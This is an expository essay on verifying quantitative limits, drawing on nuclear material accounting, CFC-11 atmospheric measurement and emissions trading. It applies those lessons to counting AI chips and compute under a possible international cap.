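Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the missing material can be used in a bomb. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, and the plutonium in used fuel in one to three months. Its traditional goals are to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the plutonium is separated, and within three months if it is still in used fuel.

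A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With an error of 1%, its balance has a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm, and no choice works well:

| Alarm if more than this is missing | Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | Chance of an alarm if someone takes 8 kg | Chance of an alarm if someone takes 80 kg |
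|---|---|---|---|
| 186 kg | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| 40 kg | 31% | 34% | 69% |
| 0 kg | 50% | 54% | 84% |

At every alarm level, a thief who takes enough for one bomb is barely more likely to set off the alarm than an honest operator. A loss has to be 3.29 standard errors to give a 95% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, which here is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Marvin Miller of MIT made this calculation in 1990 for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, then still planned, and got 246 kg.

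Lyman, a critic of the plutonium industry, thinks the agency should accept more false alarms, as airports do. But airport staff can resolve a false alarm in minutes by searching a bag, while one at a reprocessing plant can lead to a long shutdown and an accusation against a government. If false alarms happened every second or third year, officials would learn to ignore alarms.

Taking stock more often helps detect a sudden theft. In one week the plant handles about 154 kg, and a 1% measurement error is only about 1.5 kg, so a missing 8 kg would stand out. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so the operator has to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant is running. A patient thief could also take 150 grams a week, far less than the weekly error, and have nearly 8 kg by the end of the year.

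Adding up the results from several years makes a sustained theft easier to detect, if the errors are independent. Over ten years the standard error of the total grows to about 253 kg, while a steady loss of 80 kg a year grows to 800 kg. The agency would detect a loss of that size about 94% of the time, but by then the thief would have 100 significant quantities.

The expected error for reprocessing was 1% when Miller wrote and is the same in the 2022 glossary. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the agency still could not be confident of detecting in time the removal of enough material for many bombs.

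### The missing plutonium at Tokai-mura

A plant at Tokai-mura in Japan began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and its operator soon noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment. The operator and the American laboratory at Los Alamos built an instrument to measure the powder without removing it from the glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling plutonium). By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, nearly nine significant quantities.

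The operator's explanation was plausible, but the instrument had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg on a total of 69 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium seemed to be in the glove boxes, the agency therefore could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. It wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly. The operator refused, and the dispute stayed private until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made it public in May 1994.

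Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had settled as dust in 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). The operator shut the plant, recovered the dust and installed new equipment, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. Nobody seems to have stolen any plutonium, but establishing this took more than two years after the case became public, while the goal was one month. The remaining uncertainty could still have been larger than a significant quantity.

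Dust kept sticking to the equipment at this plant, so the errors were correlated from year to year and the gap kept growing. Independent random errors would have partly cancelled. The glossary defines a systematic error as one that stays constant over a series of measurements, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

The reprocessing plant at the same site had a similar problem on a larger scale. In January 2003 the government said the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have (The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003)). By April it had revised the gap to 59 kg (The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003)), attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The agency had agreed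 with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*). The remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, but more than seven significant quantities.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

A thief who knows the size of the measurement error can take material without falsifying the records and let the loss pass as error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF", short for "material unaccounted for". The thief can also falsify the records, or use what the glossary calls MUF tuners, which are entries such as waste and processing losses that can bring the balance to any desired figure if nobody checks them. An operator could also borrow plutonium from another plant for the day of the inspection.

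Inspectors therefore make their own measurements on a random sample and compare them with the operator's. They also match one site's shipments against another's receipts. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. One type of seal runs a loop of optical fibre around a container and records every time someone opens it. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor the doors and passages through which material would have to leave. If the seal on a store of plutonium is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again, and measurement errors in the rest of the plant don't affect the amount recorded for that store.

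The Japanese government has answered worries about the material balance by pointing to seals and surveillance. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center counters in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that the balance remains the core of the system, and that small yearly differences can add up to more than a significant quantity.

A leak at the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain is evidence both for and against material accounting. A broken pipe spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and several safety instruments were faulty. The plant's accounting staff were the first to notice that something was wrong, but not until March 2005, eight months after the leak began.

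All of this requires inspectors to have access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites there in June 2025. It had estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, roughly ten significant quantities, and had verified all but 8 kg of that. In July, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that its goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Nearly a year after the attacks, the IAEA said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it could provide no information on the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stock.

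### A balance for chips and one for chip-hours

For AI chips, the world's balance would be:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips retired or lost − chips declared

Chips are like fuel assemblies in that inspectors can count them and each can have a serial number. A single country would add imports to its recorded total and subtract exports. The difference between that total and the inspectors' count should be zero, and if it isn't, the register shows which chips are missing. This is a big advantage over plutonium, but it disappears for chips that nobody registered when they left the factory, because outsiders have to estimate their number from production or power use.

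Even a perfect count can give a wrong total if the categories leave something out. In March 2011 a Japanese utility loaded fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor that then never started. The plutonium no longer counted as fresh fuel in storage, and no other category covered it, so it was missing from two of Japan's annual declarations (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014)). Chips that have reached a data centre but are not yet running could easily be left out in the same way.

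Retired chips are the obvious equivalent of a MUF tuner. An owner could write off 10,000 working chips as broken and move them to another building, so inspectors would have to watch chips being destroyed or collect the remains. They could also compare the seller's record of each shipment with the buyer's.

A second balance covers what the chips did:

chip-hours available = chip-hours used + chip-hours idle

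One million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours in a year. This balance is harder to check than the one for plutonium, because a chip-hour leaves nothing to weigh. At Tokai-mura, the operator could open the glove boxes years later and find the dust. An inspector who doubts last March's chip-hours has only the records and meter readings from March. An owner can also easily hide work by overstating idle time. If 7% of a fleet is idle, as in Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, an owner who reports 13% can secretly use the other 6%. Seals could help if the owner disconnects spare racks and lets inspectors seal their power supply.

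### When 60,000 missing chips matter

Dean and Larsen's 6% error is an estimate for audits of how companies divide their compute. The same error in a count of one million chips would leave 60,000 unaccounted for. If these were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Whether that is a lot depends on the smallest violation that would matter, which is the equivalent of a significant quantity:

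| Smallest forbidden training run | H100s needed to do it in a year | Forbidden runs that 60,000 H100s could do in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | about 760 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 7 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | none |

The first row shows the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which a 6% error would make unenforceable. On all 60,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 12 hours and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about 48 days, so monthly stocktaking could interrupt only the longer run.

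If nobody can detect an excess of less than 6%, a cap of 100 units on total compute in effect allows up to 106. That may be tolerable, because in the rough model of software progress that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, 6% more research compute speeds up progress by less than 3%. But if a company may use only 15% of its compute for research, hiding 6% of its whole fleet and using it all for research would speed up its progress by about 16%.

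The parties could lower the cap to 94 to make up for the error, but then honest parties would lose 6 units while a cheat lost nothing. Leaving the error uncounted also rewards bad meters, since the party with the largest error can hide the most. One remedy is to add each party's error to its reported figure when counting it against the cap. A party that reports 40 units with an error of 6% would use up 42.4 units of the cap, and one with an error of 1% would use up only 40.4, which gives both a reason to measure well.

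### Adding errors across parties

Suppose A, B and C report 40, 35 and 20 units, and each figure has a standard error of 6%. The errors are then 2.4, 2.1 and 1.2 units. If they are independent, one party's overestimate often offsets another's underestimate, and the error of the total is:

√(2.4² + 2.1² + 1.2²) ≈ 3.4 units

If the three parties' errors of 2.4, 2.1 and 1.2 units are independent, the error of the total is about 3.4 units, or 3.6% of the total of 95. With ten parties of equal size, each with the same 6% error, it would be 1.9%. But if all three parties make the same percentage error in the same direction, the error of the total is 2.4 + 2.1 + 1.2 = 5.7 units, or 6%, and adding more parties wouldn't reduce that percentage.

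A shared error gives the group a wrong answer more often than independent errors do. If the three have actually used 95 units, the reported total exceeds the cap of 100 about 7% of the time with independent errors and about 19% with a shared one. If C's use has grown to 29 units, bringing the true total to 104, the group wrongly appears to comply about 14% of the time with independent errors and 26% with a shared one.

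A shared error is quite likely for compute. If all the parties use the same table to convert chips into H100-equivalents, and the table undervalues a new chip that they all buy, every figure will be too low. A flaw in a shared meter design or a shared assumption about utilisation would have a similar effect. The IAEA estimates systematic errors by measuring standards, which are samples of known content. Parties to a compute limit could run a job with a known number of operations on each cluster and compare the meter readings with that number.

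Calibration doesn't help with deliberate errors, which all go in the same direction because every party gains by reporting too little. If A, B and C each use their full hidden allowance, the total is 5.7 units too low, however well their meters perform in a test. A secure sum would also conceal which of them had underreported.

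## CFC-11: how outside measurement exposed undeclared production

If every party reports too little, adding up their reports won't reveal it, so someone has to measure the total independently. Atmospheric scientists did this with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once common in insulating foam and cooling equipment. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out such gases, governments report their production to a United Nations secretariat. The treaty allowed no CFC-11 production from 2010, and the reports showed almost none since 2006. Their air measurements showed that the reports could not be complete.

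### From concentration to emissions

CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and stays there for about 50 years. Natural processes remove roughly 2% of it each year, as the Associated Press (2018) explained when the discovery became public. Anyone who knows how fast a bath drains can work out from the water level how fast the tap is running, and the same reasoning gives the world's emissions:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

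Around 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. One part per trillion is roughly 23,000 tonnes, so the total was about 5.3 million tonnes. With an average lifetime of 57.5 years, about 92,000 tonnes of that would break down each year. But the concentration was falling by only about one part per trillion a year, or 23,000 tonnes. New emissions must have replaced the other 69,000 tonnes.

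*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) gives a more careful version of this calculation, using air from 12 remote sites. It estimates emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 with a standard error of 5,000.

The lifetime could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years. In the simple calculation above, that range puts emissions between 56,000 and 100,000 tonnes. But a wrong lifetime shifts the estimates for earlier years in the same direction, so it adds only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty of the increase. The scientists could therefore measure a change in emissions much more precisely than the emissions themselves.

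Changes in high-altitude winds were a more serious problem, because they also affect how fast CFC-11 disappears. Using three-dimensional models of the atmosphere, Montzka and colleagues concluded that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate. But winds alone could not explain the measurements. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases, and that air had passed over eastern Asia.

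Old foam leaks CFC-11, so emissions alone do not prove new production. In 2008 foams and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of the gas. If the production reports were right, this old stock must have been leaking about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11, but Montzka and colleagues expected those releases to increase slowly, with the increase starting in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

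### From emissions to a place

Finding the source required stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. In a study published in 2019, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 rises sharply when the wind brings pollution from a nearby source. With a wind model, they traced the air in each peak back over the land it had crossed, then used statistics to estimate the map of emissions that best explained all the peaks together.

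The study attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station near enough. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the American agency that runs one of the two global measurement networks, gives these later estimates:

| Period | World emissions, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
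|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (eastern China) or 2014–2018 (world) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The air measurements could narrow the source to a province, but identifying the industry or factory took people on the ground. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 after the ban. It also says the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*.

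China's inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found far less production than the measurements implied, but emissions still fell sharply. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates a drop of 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) reports that eastern China's emissions had returned to their earlier level. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside it, had risen and fallen in a similar way, a pattern that factory production would explain but old foam would not.

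The extra emissions began around 2013. Montzka and colleagues submitted their first paper on the emissions in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, so detection took about five years. Correction took little more than a year. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, describes the episode as the first known substantive violation of the protocol. The protocol's members have since moved to expand measurements in key regions, according to the University of Bristol (2021).

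How much CFC-11 the factories made is still unclear, because most of the gas may still be inside the foam. If half of the CFC-11 escapes during manufacture, 20,000 tonnes of extra emissions imply 40,000 tonnes of production, but if only a fifth escapes, they imply 100,000. In 2021, Montzka and colleagues estimated production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. They could not rule out that some production continued in 2019.

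Atmospheric measurement is close to an ideal check on a limit that applies to a total, because it captures emissions from every source, declared or not, without requiring producers to disclose their records. Its main weakness is that it can miss small violations. This violation raised world emissions by about a quarter, but one of a few thousand tonnes would have been hard to distinguish from error. Tracing the source also reduced privacy somewhat, because the stations used for it measured one region's emissions separately.

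### Why compute has no atmosphere

A station in Hawaii can sample CFC-11 from a factory thousands of kilometres away because the gas is long-lived and mixes into the shared atmosphere. A training run releases no such substance. Its chips turn electricity into heat, which soon disperses and is no different from the heat of a steelworks.

Researchers therefore have to estimate the world total for compute by adding up its parts, such as each manufacturer's sales or each data centre's capacity. This is the reverse of what happened with CFC-11, where researchers measured the total first and then struggled to find its parts. The compute total omits anything researchers fail to find, and the method offers no privacy because they have to estimate each developer's figure to get the sum.

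### Chips, sales and customs records

The broadest estimates start with the companies that design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' estimates to work out how many chips each designer has delivered. If a company earned $30 billion from chips that sell for about $30,000 each, it sold about a million. Most of the 90% ranges extend from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipments directly, and least confident about Amazon.

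A delivered chip may not be running yet. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The difference of 4 million comes entirely from assuming that installation takes three months. Because sales grow so fast, a slightly longer delay would lower the operating total considerably.

Checking the sales figures against the supply chain can help, much as carbon tetrachloride helped with CFC-11. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use. If factories used enough memory for 3 million chips and the designers reported selling 2 million, the difference would need an explanation.

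Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. National figures, especially China's, are less certain than the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little.

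Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute reached China in breach of American export controls, a figure nobody reports. Its estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's, so an error that hardly affects a world total could change the finding on whether one country had kept to its quota.

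The figure combines two estimates. One starts from chips that went missing outside China and gives about 530,000, and the other starts from sales inside China and gives about 700,000. Their agreement is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about how much of the trade is discovered. For the missing chips, Epoch AI's range for that share is 10 to 80%. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000, is also fairly close, but it builds on the same study as part of Epoch AI's model. The evidence on CFC-11 was much stronger, because two independent networks with different instruments recorded the same fall.

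### Electricity and satellite images

Power is a useful cross-check because chips can't run without it. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power grew between nine and ten times, but Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about 17 times, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A gigawatt corresponded to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025. An outsider who knows only the power could therefore misjudge the compute by almost a factor of two.

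Capacity also differs from consumption. Epoch AI finds that data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 100 megawatts on average could therefore have a capacity of 125 to 167 megawatts.

Satellites can show where much of this capacity is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise a large data centre's main halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. In its two case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Outside observation can already correct some public claims about data centres, as air measurements corrected the reports on CFC-11. But satellite images don't show the chips, and their type and number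 are hard to infer from the building.

Analysts fill that gap with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate relies on images, a model that estimates power from cooling equipment, company disclosures, and knowledge of which chips Huawei could get. It implies about 480,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, roughly half the figure for OpenAI in 2025, so assuming the wrong chips would badly distort the result.

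Incomplete coverage is the larger problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its database included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A database with less than half of the total can't show that a limit on the total holds. Estimates based on sales have to cover the rest, and they don't show where the chips are.

### Capacity but not use

All these methods estimate how much computing the chips could do. If 16 million H100-equivalents ran without a break for a year, they could perform at most about 5 × 10²⁹ operations at 16-bit precision, subject to error in the chip count. A 90-day training run on 10,000 H100s is only about 0.006% of that, too little to notice in the world total. The CFC-11 check worked because the violation was large compared with the total, but many limits on AI concern violations that are tiny compared with the world's compute.

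Company accounts give the best public clues about how compute is used, but this means relying on the companies again. Epoch AI, for example, relied on reported figures to estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* similarly argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without knowing who the customers are. An outside estimate can therefore test the number of chip-hours available, but not how the owner divided them between work and idle time.

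A shared cap on the capacity of a few developers looks like a more promising use, but even there the errors are large. Epoch AI's total of 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading American developers could range from roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million if the errors are independent, and from 4.3 to 8.8 million if they all go in the same direction. Neither range would show whether the group had complied with a cap of 7 million.

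These figures could still expose a grossly false declaration. If the five developers declared a total of 3 million, well below even the lowest figure, inspectors would have good reason to ask for access. Tracking changes over time would help less than it did with CFC-11. The gas's lifetime hardly changes from year to year, so an error in estimating it mostly cancels when years are compared. But each new generation of chips brings different prices, power needs and conversion errors.

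Outside estimates of compute at least arrive quickly. Epoch AI published its estimate of third-quarter shipments of Google's AI chips, about 2 million H100-equivalents, on 4 November 2026. Speed matters because the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and a violation of an AI limit took five years to detect, as the new CFC-11 did, each quarter's additions would by then be almost 100 times as large as when the violation began.

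## Emissions trading: meters, auditors and penalties

Nobody can measure compute by sampling the air, so a limit on it has to rely on readings from equipment that the owners run. Regulators of air pollution have relied on such readings since the 1990s, mostly under a system called cap-and-trade. The government caps the year's total emissions, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets polluters trade them. At the end of the year, each polluter must hand over enough permits to cover what it emitted. A permit is in effect a unit of quota that its holder can sell, so, as with quotas, nobody has to compute a joint sum.

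### The American Acid Rain Program

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues about 8.95 million allowances a year. Under federal regulations, each allowance permits the emission of up to one ton. In 2023 the sulphur dioxide rules applied to 3,236 generating units at 1,135 plants, according to EPA's *Progress Report*. Making sure every plant is covered is fairly easy, because power plants are hard to hide and sell their electricity through the grid.

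At a coal-fired plant, the year goes like this:

1. A monitor in the chimney measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas. Multiplying the two gives the emissions for each hour. At 400 parts per million and 60 million cubic feet of gas an hour, a unit emits about two tons.
2. The plant records these figures every hour and sends them to EPA electronically each quarter.
3. By about 1 March, the plant's account must hold at least one allowance for every ton it emitted in the previous year. The owner can buy any that are missing.
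4. EPA permanently withdraws those allowances.
5. A plant that is short pays a penalty and also gives up allowances from the following year, as EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* explains.

The owner must pay the penalty without waiting for a demand, and no official has to decide whether to punish the plant or how severely. EPA calculates the penalty as $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2023) put the figure for 2024 at $4,928 a ton.

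EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) reports emissions of 936,000 tons for 2021, 94% below 1990, and full compliance. Trading caused only part of that drop, since later regulations and cheap natural gas pushed emissions far below the cap. Plants now emit about a tenth of what the allowances permit, so the allowances are almost worthless. In 2024 EPA auctioned 250,000 of them for $5,000, or two cents each. No plant would risk a fine of $4,928 to save two cents, so full compliance in recent years is a weak test of the penalties. The years around 2005 were a better test, because an allowance then cost more than $1,000 at times, and compliance was still nearly perfect.

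### Making a broken monitor expensive

An owner who wants to hide emissions could simply let the monitor fail. The program's monitoring rules, known as Part 75, therefore fill every missing hour with a substitute value, which gets higher as the monitor becomes less reliable. For the concentration of sulphur dioxide, the standard method is:

| Share of hours in the past year with valid readings | Short gap | Longer gap |
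|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
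| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same |

Suppose a unit normally emits two tons an hour and could emit at most six. If its monitor has worked less than 80% of the time and misses another 100 hours, the rule counts those hours at the maximum rate, so the owner has to surrender 600 allowances instead of 200. If the rule always used the average, the owner could save money by switching off the monitor and the pollution controls together.

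The rules treat inaccurate monitors similarly. Testers regularly compare each monitor with a reference instrument. If the monitor reads too low by more than chance would explain, the plant has to scale its readings up until the monitor passes another test. If it reads too high, the plant can't scale the readings down. This gives the owner a reason to keep the monitor accurate, and it corrects the kind of constant error that made the plutonium accounts at Tokai-mura hard to reconcile.

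The financial penalty from the missing-data rule depends on the price of allowances. At $1,000 each, the 400 extra allowances in the example would cost the owner $400,000, but at the 2024 auction price they would cost $8 in total. A substitute value deters cheating only if the cap is tight enough to make allowances scarce.

The pandemic also disrupted emissions monitoring less than it disrupted New START inspections. According to EPA's *Emission Monitoring Regulatory Actions*, the agency temporarily changed its rules on substitute data in April 2020 for units whose quality tests were late because of Covid-19. Without the change, plants with working monitors would have had to report inflated emissions because testers couldn't travel. Automatic meters can run for a while without site visits, but someone eventually has to test them.

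PolicyRisk's *EPA Renews Acid-Rain Paperwork, Keeping the Forms Coming* (2025) puts the cost of the program's monitoring and reporting at about $286 million a year for 1,195 respondents, or roughly $240,000 each, which would be a trivial sum for a leading AI developer.

Anyone can download each unit's hourly emissions from EPA and look up how many allowances its owner holds. E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* used EPA's figures to show that coal plants' sulphur dioxide emissions rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025. An AI developer would refuse to publish an hourly record of its computing.

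### Europe's calculated emissions

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, mainly limits carbon dioxide. Most plants in it have no chimney monitor for the gas, because nearly all the carbon in a fuel leaves the chimney as carbon dioxide. They calculate their emissions:

emissions = fuel burned × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the amount of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that actually burns, usually close to 1. A plant that burns a million tonnes of hard coal, at 25 gigajoules per tonne and 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, emits about 2.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Sulphur emissions are harder to calculate, because the share that pollution controls remove varies from hour to hour.

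A national authority approves each plant's monitoring plan in advance, including which scales, laboratory tests and factors it will use. The largest plants must generally know the amount of fuel they burn to within 1.5%. An accredited verifier then checks the annual report and treats an error as material if it exceeds 5% of the plant's emissions, or 2% at plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. For the coal plant above, 2% is about 48,000 tonnes, worth €3.4 million at €70 per allowance. A plant that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances.

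Compute accounts would look more like the European system than the American one if developers calculated their training compute from the size of a model and its training data. But a coal supplier's invoice gives the verifier independent evidence of how much fuel was bought, while the developer itself keeps the records of a model's size and data.

European plants choose and pay their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. Accreditation limits this conflict, since a verifier that approves false reports can lose its licence. A lead auditor also has to take a break from a plant after five annual verifications.

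The EU's public log shows each plant's free allowances, its verified emissions and the allowances it surrendered. Transfers between accounts become public only after three years, so that traders can't watch each other's positions. Production figures and other commercial details used in the calculation can stay confidential.

Even yearly totals can be sensitive. In spring 2006, countries began to release the first year's verified emissions, which showed that governments had issued more allowances than plants needed. Within weeks, the price of an allowance fell by more than half from about €30. Anyone who had seen the figures early could have made a large profit.

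### Tax fraud and stolen allowances

The European system's worst scandals, including a tax fraud around 2009, did not involve false emissions figures. Criminals had previously run the same fraud with goods such as mobile phones. A trader bought allowances from another EU country without paying value added tax, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared before paying it to the government. On a million allowances at €13 each, with tax at 20%, the trader would have stolen €2.6 million. Because allowances were electronic, the fraud could be repeated with the same ones within minutes. In December 2009, Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that governments had lost about €5 billion in 18 months and that fraud made up as much as 90% of the trading in some countries. Governments largely stopped it by making the buyer responsible for the tax.

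Thieves also targeted the registries, the databases of who owned which allowances. In early 2010 they sent fake emails to account holders, including many in Germany, to get their passwords. In November that year, the cement maker Holcim lost 1.6 million allowances from its accounts in Romania. In January 2011, thieves took about 475,000 from an account in the Czech registry, whose staff had evacuated the building after a bomb threat. The European Commission suspended transfers across the system, and some national registries stayed closed for weeks. The EU later replaced the national registries with a single one that had stronger checks on who could move allowances and a delay before transfers took effect.

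The thefts moved allowances without creating any, so they did not raise the cap. But they showed that a system can measure emissions well and still lose track of who has the right to emit, which would also matter for tradable compute permits. Confidentiality also made recovery harder. The Commission refused to tell Holcim who held its stolen allowances, and Holcim lost the court case that followed.

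### Auditors who don't depend on the factory

Researchers have directly measured the problem that arises when a polluter pays its own verifier. Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

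But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to carry out properly. This suggested that some auditors were making up their readings. In an experiment with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

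1. They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

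Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, while the checks found that 59% did. The auditors had a habit of reporting figures slightly below the limit, which look compliant without looking too good:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | In auditors' reports | In repeated measurements |
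|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned at random and paid centrally | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. The incentives therefore mattered more than differences in skill or character between the firms.

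Rechecking 20% of reports is enough because auditors make many reports, and one who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but nobody had assigned the bonus at random.

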